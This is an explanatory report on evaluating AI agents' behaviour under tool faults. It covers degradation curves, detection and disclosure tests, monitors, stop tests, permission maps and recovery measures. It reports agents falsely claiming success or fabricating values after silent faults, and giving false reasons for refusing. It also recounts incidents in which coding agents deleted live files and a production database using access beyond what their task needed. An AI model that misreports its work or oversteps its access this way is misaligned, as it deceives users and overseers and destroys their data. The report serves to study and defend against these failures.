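The agent in the first test probably encountered faults on far fewer than 20% of its calls. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the injector retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the experiments ran this code, only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls reached the agent as faults.

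On a task with ten tool calls, an agent would then encounter at least one fault 19% of the time. Even an agent that failed every task with a fault but performed as usual on the rest would get a robustness score of about 0.81. A high score was therefore almost guaranteed, just as a low score was in an experiment that disabled every tool. The two results are compatible, and neither is a good estimate of how an agent would cope with, say, one broken tool out of five.

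Fault persistence is the most plausible single explanation for the gap, because retrying a call works only if the fault has gone away. Of the four schedules in AgentChaos, the persistent one caused the largest losses. But it also injects the most faults, so the losses may come from how common the faults are rather than how long they last.

The choice of models may matter too. Rabanser and colleagues included several small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini, and most still scored near the ceiling, which suggests that an agent doesn't need a frontier model to cope with faults this mild. But in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors for which the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did, so models like these could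 do badly even when faults are brief.

No one seems to have tested these explanations separately on the same agents and tasks. A simple experiment would keep the share of failing calls at 20% and vary only which calls fail. In one version, calls would fail at random, and in the other, a single tool that accounts for a fifth of the calls would stay broken. Running both versions with gpt-oss-120B and a frontier model would show how much the model matters. Scoring every run both as right or wrong and from 0 to 10 would isolate the effect of the scale.

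### Drawing a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots the share of tasks that succeed against the fault rate the evaluator sets. Suppose a task needs one successful call to each of five tools, and each attempt fails independently with probability f. An agent that tries each call up to r times completes the task with probability (1 − f^r)^5.

| Fault rate | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
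|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 77% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 82% | 96% |
| 40% | 8% | 42% | 72% |

These columns describe temporary faults. If each tool is permanently broken with probability f, retries don't help, and all three agents follow the "one try" column. An evaluator should therefore plot separate curves for temporary and permanent faults. If the two curves nearly coincide, the agent probably isn't retrying, or its retries aren't working.

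The curve starts at the agent's performance without faults, and its slope shows how much performance falls as the fault rate rises. A sudden drop means that a small change in conditions could take the agent from normal service to near-total failure. Finding such a drop requires testing several fault rates, such as the five in the table. ReliabilityBench used only two levels, which are too few to show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually.

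The number of faults that fired is a poor choice for the horizontal axis because it depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that keeps trying after an error meets more faults than one that gives up after the first. Among Iannillo and colleagues' runs with at least one fault, those with more faults scored slightly higher, if anything.

Measuring performance at each fault rate takes more runs than evaluators tend to expect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 85% requires about 680 independent runs at each of the two fault rates, though matched runs can reduce the number. Reporting both the percentage points lost and the share of performance retained also helps. An agent that falls from 95% to 76% and one that falls from 50% to 40% both keep 80% of their performance, but the first fails 19 more tasks per hundred and the second fails 10 more.

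The success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent degraded gracefully, so the graph needs a second line for harmful failures. Suppose two refund agents, F and G, each handle 1,000 claims.

| | F, no faults | F, 20% faults | G, no faults | G, 20% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved correctly | 900 | 700 | 900 | 800 |
| Handed to staff | 90 | 290 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong payment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

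Under faults, agent F hands over the claims it can't resolve, while agent G pays them wrongly. If a handover costs $8 and a wrong payment $200, F's handovers and errors cost $4,320 and G's cost $22,720. A plot of success rates alone would make G look more robust, because its success rate falls half as far as F's.

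## Testing whether an agent notices and reports a failure

Agent G's wrong payments would do even more damage if nobody knew about them. If an agent stops and reports an error, people can start to contain the damage. A silent failure looks like success and can continue until someone discovers it another way. Suppose an agent handles 40 refunds a day for a shop, and the refund tool breaks. If the agent reports the problem on the first day, staff have at most 40 refunds to reissue. If it instead tells customers that their money is on its way, the first complaints might come two weeks later, when 560 refunds are missing.

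False reports of success are common in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models. In one, an agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through, but the database had no record of it. Agents falsely claimed success in almost half of the failed airline and retail tasks. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they did so in only 3% of failures. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks had them, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

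### Four separate measures

A test needs several measures because an agent can notice a fault without reporting it, or report it but give the wrong reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Faulted runs in which the agent treats the result as a problem / all faulted runs | False alarms in runs without a fault |
| Accurate disclosure | Failures that the agent reports with the right reason / all failures | Reports of failure when the task succeeded |
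| Suitable escalation | Needed requests for help that the agent makes / all needed requests | Unnecessary requests |
| Fabrication | Faulted runs in which the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported result / all faulted runs | The same rate without faults |

An agent that complained about every tool result would detect every fault, so detection rates need to be compared with false-alarm rates. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents detected 91.3% of faults with an error message and 58.8% of plausible wrong values, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had succeeded. Detection was therefore 64.5 percentage points above the false-alarm rate for faults with an error message and 32 points above it for plausible wrong values. The paper infers detection from what the agent writes, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed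 it. Evaluators can partly distinguish these cases by also recording whether the agent checked a second source.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into four groups by how the agent discloses a failure. If a customer asks for an account balance and the tool returns garbled text, an agent giving an honest report says that the value was unreadable. In an unfaithful refusal, the agent gives a false reason, such as that it isn't allowed to look up balances. In a hedged answer, it passes on the text with a warning, and in a fabrication, it presents the text or an invented sum as the balance. The honest report and the unfaithful refusal both withhold the number, but the refusal could send staff looking for a permissions problem that doesn't exist.

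Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", though neither requires an intent to deceive. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such answers to 14.1% of 688 questions. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. Telling the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. However, every tool in this test failed, so a model that always declared failure would have looked perfect. An operator should test the instruction with working tools before relying on it.

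Agents can misreport even obvious failures. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), six models claimed success in 22.8% of answers even though they could see that a tool had failed. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% in scenarios that forced a choice between answers and near zero in neutral ones. A format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced the overall rate to 0.8%, though this test also lacked working tools. Disclosure tests should include users who demand an answer or ask the agent to hide the failure, since neutral requests may produce almost no false claims of success.

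*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures escalation with a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of the points needing human input that its questions address:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four such points. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and cover all four points, has a precision of 8%, a recall of 100% and an Ask-F1 of 0.15. An agent that asks only two questions, both relevant and each about a different point, scores 0.67. The formula lowers the score of agents that ask many irrelevant questions, but it doesn't account for the cost of each mistake. *Act or Escalate* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong action against the labour cost of a handover. For the refund agent, a wrong action costs $200 and a handover costs $8, so one missed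 escalation costs as much as 25 unnecessary ones.

### Fabrication after a tool fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment where agents work with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it if a tool fails. Some of the nine fault types are loud, such as a timeout or a denied permission. Others are silent and return incomplete or corrupted data as if the call had worked. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right answer was $48,750.

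Four agents completed 2,100 runs set up with a fault. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 51% |

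Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in the most runs, mainly because it failed so often. The label "honest failure" is generous because it includes runs that ended without any answer.

Incomplete data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. Denied permission did so in 15.3%, and usually led to an honest failure instead. The 38.3% figure probably understates the effect of missing data, because the incomplete-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. If all the fabrications came from runs where data was actually missing, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

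A second experiment supports the idea that the content of a tool's response affects how often agents fabricate. It varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was small (37% and 33%), so this model fabricated often with either response. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without a fault but don't report how often agents fabricated in those runs, so it is unclear how much of the fabrication the faults caused.

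The evidence is weak for the paper's broader conclusion that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, and testing different models could reverse their order.

The proposed mechanism is "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of runs where a fault returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, so the agents needed a reason to doubt the result.

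Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, which suggests that reasoning helps them avoid fabricating. Yet *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families. The results are compatible because the first experiment removed reasoning from the same agents, while the second compared models with different training. Buyers can't assume that the reasoning version of a model is safer.

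### What a monitor can catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, which combines a stronger language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with ordinary code. Once an error appears, the model reviews each step and can tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the stated values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple sums, averages and counts. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. An earlier version relied on the model to recognize fabrications, and its 118 vetoes rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

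The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from a stronger model's advice, since the two Llama agents improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

With incomplete data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 runs because no error appeared. The final check also helped little, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. An instruction not to fabricate had no benefit for the same reason. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent faults into explicit errors before they reach the model. For example, software around the database tool could compare the number of rows returned with the number expected and report an error if they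 differ.

### PlanBench-XL

Wrong data can also disrupt later steps. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools as it works, and each task needs at least five successful tool calls. The researchers can replace useful tools with ones that return an error, silently return a wrong value, or do something related but different. There is always at least one way left to reach the answer.

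GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with no tools blocked. Its accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route remained and to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. The last drop mainly measures how well the agent can find a long route, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent noticed the faults.

The comparison of fault types is more relevant. With the same tools blocked, silent wrong values reduced accuracy more than error messages or misleading tools did for all four models tested this way. After calling a tool that silently returned a wrong value, agents tried to use the value in a later call 42.2% of the time. They never tried to use an error message this way. Many of the wrong values should have been easy to recognize, such as the paper's example of a refund status of "tuna". The benchmark rejects calls that use such values, so these figures measure attempts to pass an error on,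 which a live system might not stop.

The models also differed in how they ended a failed run.

| Model | Tasks solved, nothing blocked | Most common ending of a failed run | Share of failures, nothing blocked | Share of failures, tools blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | Says it can't determine the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
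| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.2% | Keeps searching without an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved more tasks than GPT-5.4 but probably also gave more wrong answers. In 1,000 tasks with nothing blocked, it would give about 217 wrong values and GPT-5.4 at most 109, assuming few failures were formatting errors. Liu and colleagues criticize GPT-5.4 for giving up on tasks it had been told were solvable. That is a fair criticism of its planning, but an operator can hand an unanswered question to a person, while a wrong answer may go straight to a customer.

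### Whether the agent could have known

These results show that errors spread, but not whether the agents had seen evidence of those errors. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions. In its airline example, a customer asks an agent to change a reservation. The test blocks the update, but the tool still returns "success". The agent can discover the problem by looking up the reservation, which hasn't changed.

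In Run A, the agent falsely tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation. In Run B, it looks up the reservation first and still makes the same false statement. A test that recorded only the statement would not distinguish the two runs, although only the agent in Run B had contrary evidence when it spoke.

The benchmark records two moments:

- T_E is when valid contrary evidence has fully reached the agent.
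- T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact after the fault, in a message, a tool call or a handover to a person.

T_S comes before T_E in Run A and after it in Run B. Evidence is valid only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concerns the same booking and request, is unaffected by the fault, and is enough to contradict the claim. A reservation record from before the attempted change would not qualify.

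The study covers 1,191 runs with five agents and four kinds of fault. Its main analysis includes 141 runs with a suppressed update, and in 101 of them the agent relied on the false report of success. The agent eventually saw contrary evidence in 44 of those 101 runs, but in only 17 before it first relied on the report. The table gives the full breakdown, reconstructed from the published shares.

| When contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Agent relied on the false report |
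|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% figure measures how often the error spread. Only the first row can show that an agent ignored evidence, and the rate there was 30%. That row doesn't compare the five agents well, because two of them account for 54 of its 57 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs without seeing contrary evidence, so its results don't show how it would have responded to such evidence.

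Failing to look for the evidence is still a weakness, since every case had a permitted way to get it in time. But it needs a different remedy, such as software that automatically rereads a record after each change. In a related experiment, removing a cue to reread the reservation reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none and raised the number that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

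The same question applies to the other tests. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changed some numbers by 20% to 60%. An agent that had seen no other source for a number might have had no way to notice the change, whereas a refund status of "tuna" is clearly wrong even without a second source. The paper's 58.8% detection rate could therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it appears.

### Checking the grader

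A convincing false report of success can fool both customers and AI judges. Advani tested whether five AI judges could tell false reports of success from true ones by reading transcripts. Each judge was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success.

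Grading is easier when the judge knows the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two judges to classify agents' behaviour in categories such as drift and fabrication, and the judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58. When the judges compared final answers with the known answer and chose among three outcomes, kappa rose to 0.91. However, all the judges were Claude models and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a check by people.

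It is harder to grade when an agent first relied on a false fact. An AI judge in SSCBench was given a description of the false fact and the evidence against it, but identified the exact step in only 49% of applicable runs. In 20 other runs, the agent encountered the false fact without relying on it, and the judge wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them. To check the automatic labels used for the study's own measurements, three people independently labelled 120 runs and a fourth settled disagreements. The automatic labels matched the human labels on whether the agent relied on the false fact in 111 of the 120 runs, and on whether the evidence came before or after first use in 66 of 70.

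### A checklist for reporting a silent-failure test

A report on such a test should include:

1. The faults, whether each produced an error message, and the number of runs in which it fired and changed what the agent saw.
2. The evidence that could have revealed each silent fault, and how the agent could have obtained it.
3. The number of runs in which that evidence arrived before first use, after it or never, with the number of errors in each group.
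4. Results for the same tasks with working tools, including false alarms, needless reports of failure and fabrications.
5. The number of correct answers, honest reports, false explanations, fabrications and runs without an answer, so that readers can calculate rates for all runs and for failures alone.
6. The number of needed requests for help that the agent made and missed, the number of unnecessary ones, and the cost of each kind of mistake.
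7. The exact instructions about tool failures, any cue to check results, and any pressure from the user to give an answer.
8. What the grader could see, in particular whether it had the right answer or the final state of the database.
9. How many runs people graded independently, how well they agreed, and how many silent failures the automatic grader missed or wrongly reported.

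## Measuring how far damage spreads before it is stopped

An honest report of a failure limits the damage only if it comes before the damage is complete. In September 2026, a developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent told the developer it had broken something, but its script had already finished, according to Antipov (2026) in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

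Four quantities describe how far such damage goes.

| Quantity | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affected extent | The records, accounts, systems or people that the failure reached | A comparison of the system before and after, with action logs |
| Potential extent | Everything the agent's permissions would have let it reach | Permission lists, credentials within the agent's reach, trial calls |
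| Rate of damage | Units harmed per second or minute | Times in the logs |
| Time to stop | The time from detection to the last harmful change | Stop tests |

If the rate is steady, they fit together like this:

affected extent = rate × (time to detection + time to stop), up to the potential extent

If a failure is too fast for anyone to intervene, only the potential extent matters.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

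The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update it in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there, including part of the project's version history.

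The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 were files in the old mirror, so the script deleted more than seven times as many files as the job required. It deleted the live files at about 468 a second.

| Time until someone stops the script | Live files lost | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 470 | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 4,700 | 90% |
| 30 seconds | 14,000 | 71% |
| 60 seconds | 28,100 | 42% |
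| 103 seconds | 48,218 | 0% |

A person who needed a minute to notice and intervene would have saved fewer than half of the files. The table is based on a steady deletion rate, which may be wrong if the script deleted most of the old mirror first.

A limit on the number of deletions would have worked better than a fast operator. If other software had counted the 7,332 files in the old mirror and paused the script after that many deletions, at least 85% of the live files would have survived. The pause would have come after about 14 seconds, without anyone having to watch. The initial file count would have had to ignore junctions, or it would have included the live files.

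The evidence for this incident is thin. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer's Reddit post has disappeared. The arithmetic is useful even if the numbers are somewhat off.

The case also shows why an agent's action log may not be enough to measure how much was affected. A log of tool calls could contain a single command, "run this script", for all 55,550 deletions. Comparing the files before and after the run would give the right count.

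The unit used to count damage also matters. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree, a separate working copy of a code project. Gaubert approved its suggested clean-up without much scrutiny, and about 30 seconds later 29 active worktrees were gone. The main loss was the unsaved work in several of them, so the number of worktrees deleted is a poor measure of the damage.

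### Testing the stop

The time to stop depends on what the agent is doing when the order arrives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that connects a model to its tools, recommends testing a stop at six moments:

- before the agent sends a request to the model
- while the model's answer is arriving
- while the agent waits for a person's approval
- while a slow hook runs (a script that starts automatically at set points)
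- while a tool runs
- while the agent waits to retry a failed call

After the stop, no new tool call or model request should start, and no process the agent launched should still be running. Testers should order events by sequence number, because a stop and a tool call can occur in the same millisecond.

Checking for leftover processes is essential. In one bug the paper describes, killing a run at the wrong moment left its command running. A stop like that in the 48,000-file case would have stopped the agent while the deletions continued.

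The paper recommends repeating the approval and slow-hook tests 30 times to catch races, in which a tool starts just as the stop arrives. But if a race makes 2% of stops fail, 30 independent tests have a 55% chance of missing it.

The speed of a safety check doesn't show how quickly a system can be stopped. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), the server's checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to each command, but that is the time needed to refuse a command, not to stop a drone that is already moving. The model can request an emergency stop, which takes at least one model turn, or two to cut the motors. In real flights, a safety pilot holds a radio switch that acts directly on the autopilot. The paper concludes that, outside experiments, a stop with a guaranteed response time must operate at a lower level than both the model and the server.

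An operator might stop a software agent by ending its processes and revoking its credentials, without involving the model. An evaluator should measure the time from using each method to the last harmful change, and report the slowest result as well as the typical one.

### Mapping what an agent can reach

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes a common way to define how far damage could spread. The evaluator draws a graph of permissions and counts every resource the agent can reach by following its links. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) limits the count to what one mistake can reach before someone has to authorize something new. The routes it lists include credentials, file permissions, network connections and other services that will act on the agent's behalf.

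In practice, an evaluator can build the map in four steps:

1. List every credential the agent can read, including any that people left in files for other purposes.
2. Write down which resources each credential opens and what it allows the agent to do to them.
3. Follow the consequences, such as a deletion that also removes backups.
4. Try the routes in a copy of the system, since the map may be wrong.

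The last step matters because even a good map can miss tools that an agent can reach. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for trimming agents' tool permissions, compared a permission graph with what was actually reachable in 200 random cases. The graph covered 93.8% of the tools reached and included 0.7 extra tools on average. The missing tools are the greater concern because one could be a route to serious damage, whereas an extra tool only takes some time to check.

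Damage can often spread further than it needs to because accounts have far more permissions than their work requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions may be there for emergencies, but an evaluator can compare the permissions granted with those used in the logs and ask the operator to justify the unused ones.

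Cutting permissions too far can leave agents without information they need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a company whose agents made decisions from incomplete information for this reason, and it recommends deciding separately what an agent can read and what it can change. It also points out that telling an agent not to use a destructive command doesn't reduce the potential extent of the damage, because the command still works.

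### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

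The two main accounts come from interested parties. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about 30 hours after the deletion, gives the founder's side. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database. Both writers say that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway one deletion command, which Railway's system carried out immediately. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

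PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The token gave access to the whole Railway account. An evaluator who listed only the tools that PocketOS meant the agent to use would have missed this access.

Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have saved the database. These limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentioned finer control over permissions only for a separate system for third-party apps. A token for managing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the site's data.

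The location of the backups also meant the damage could spread further. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest other copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded and made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway also kept disaster copies at another site. Railway recovered the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

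An evaluator should treat a backup as safe only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends keeping permission to delete backups under separate administration and outside what the agent can normally request.

The deletion took nine seconds, but its effects spread for much longer. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. The number of people affected grew all weekend, even though only one volume was ever affected.

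### GuardedAct's rollback-confidence formula

Software can also estimate the extent of an action in advance and send the riskiest ones to a person. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built GuardedAct to do this for repairs to online services. A language model proposes several repairs, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change. GuardedAct simulates each one and calculates its extent:

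B = sum over services of (share of traffic × share of the simulated time for which the service is degraded)

Here the traffic share is a service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then calculates a "rollback confidence":

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest extent among the repairs under consideration, and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how easily people can reverse this type of action. If RC is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically.

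A restart is hard to undo, with an r of only 0.1. If its extent is 40% of the maximum, its RC is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so it still runs without review. Even a completely irreversible action would pass at that extent, with an RC of exactly 0.6. A high RC may therefore mean only that the extent is small compared with the alternatives.

The choice of B_max makes this worse. Suppose the model proposes a restart with an extent of 2. If it is the only proposal, B / B_max is 1, RC is 0.1 and a person reviews it. If the model also proposes a repair with an extent of 5, the RC of the restart rises to 0.64 and the restart runs automatically, even though it is no safer than before.

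*Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by scoring each resource when the system is set up:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × data sensitivity

Sending an external email scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78, not far below the 0.88 for a production database. Anything irreversible scores at least 0.4, and an action's score doesn't depend on other proposals. But a small scope can still offset irreversibility in a weighted sum. An operator who wants people to review every irreversible action needs a separate rule, whichever formula they use.

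Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct in 500 trials with five kinds of fault. When the model's repairs ran directly, they degraded 25.6% of previously healthy services. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2%, while sending 35% of actions to people. More than half of the improvement came from restricting the model to five types of action, which alone reduced the figure to 14.2%.

The evidence for the gate itself is harder to interpret. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised the share of successful recoveries from 65% to 94%. Removing the gate should be the same as lowering the threshold to zero, yet the paper reports that removing the gate reduced recoveries by 14 to 20 percentage points.

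### Spread between agents

When agents pass work to one another, the damage from a wrong result includes whatever other agents do with it. How the damage spreads depends on how the agents are connected. Pan and colleagues note that a chain of agents can lose evidence through repeated summaries, while a central coordinator can become a single point of failure. In a dense network, agents may reinforce one another's mistakes until they reach a false consensus.

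An evaluator can measure how far damage spreads by planting one error, such as a wrong price in a purchasing agent's report. The evaluator then counts the handoffs the error passes through uncorrected (its depth) and the agents and systems it reaches (its cascade radius), and should also record which check caught it, if any did.

Agents can also fail together without communicating, just as a monitor may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they share all their training, so Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying their failure probabilities. The table shows how wrong the result can be.

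| Arrangement | If failures are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents check the same work and each misses 1% of errors: share that both miss | 0.01% | 0% to 1% |
| Five agents work in a chain and each succeeds on 98% of tasks: share that all complete | 90.4% | 90% to 98% |

Assuming the two checkers fail independently could understate the risk by a factor of 100. Independent failures are nearly the worst case for the chain, however, because agents that fail on the same tasks spoil fewer tasks in total. So shared weaknesses matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

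*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to fail together. Changing the rest of the network around a pair made no significant difference in any of 15 comparisons, which suggests that rearranging the other agents won't remove a weakness that two copies share. The paper also proves that more data can't correct a reliability estimate based on a wrong model of the dependence between failures, because it reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the error from the wrong assumption.

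The direct approach is to give both agents the same tasks and count their joint failures. If each fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 2.5. If the evaluator instead finds 30, the second agent avoids only 20 of the first one's 50 failures.

Shared weaknesses also affect how many failures happen at once. Suppose 50 shops each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of a serious failure per day. If the failures are independent, five or more copies will fail on the same day about once in 19 years. If a shared cause, such as a bad model update, triggers every failure, all 50 will fail together about once in 100 days. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases.

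### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system can itself cause harm, which should be counted in the affected extent. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later said that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

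In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company, its cars crossed dark junctions successfully more than 7,000 times that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait. Stopping to ask may be dangerous when a whole fleet does it, even if it is the safest choice for each car.

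The same queue could form behind software agents. If 200 agents stop at once and five employees each spend two minutes per agent, the last agent will wait 80 minutes. A test on a single agent would show a wait of two minutes, so the evaluator needs to stop many at once.

Software can do other kinds of harm by stopping. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a language model responded to a memory leak by restarting services, and the disruption spread through three other services that depended on them. An agent that stops after charging a customer but before booking the delivery leaves the customer without the parcel they paid for. After each stop test, the evaluator should look for half-finished work and estimate what it would cost to fix.

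Sometimes it is better to let an agent finish its current step. This does less harm if

rate of damage × extra time < harm from stopping at once

For example, suppose stopping an agent immediately would leave ten half-finished orders that cost $20 each to fix, or $200 in total. If the agent is losing $30 a minute and needs two minutes to finish the orders, waiting costs only $60. If it is losing $3,000 a minute, waiting costs $6,000, and the operator should stop it at once.

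## Measuring what can be undone and how fast

Stopping an agent limits the damage but doesn't repair it. Restoration puts things back exactly as they were, such as by recovering a deleted file from a saved copy. Compensation is a further action that leaves people in an acceptable position, such as cancelling a wrongly booked flight for a fee. An effect that allows neither is irreversible, such as a stranger learning a customer's address.

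In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) relate these distinctions to the saga, a 1987 method for undoing the steps of long database transactions. They point out that compensation always involves some overhead, which even a better model cannot avoid once the agent has acted. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it helps operators see where to make improvements. They can add a cancellation function to a tool, or move the irreversible step to the end of the task.

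### Recovery time and lost work

Recovery time is how long it takes to restore correct service. Lost work is the recent work missing from the restored copy. Engineers usually set a limit for each, called the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective.

Suppose a shop backs up its order database at 02:00 every night. An agent corrupts the database at 16:00, and staff finish restoring the backup at 19:00. Recovery takes three hours, but the shop loses 14 hours of orders if it stops taking them at 16:00, or 17 hours if it keeps entering them in the damaged database.

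Late detection can make backups useless. If the shop keeps each backup for seven days and nobody notices the corruption for two weeks, every remaining backup contains it. An operator should keep backups for longer than a silent failure could plausibly last.

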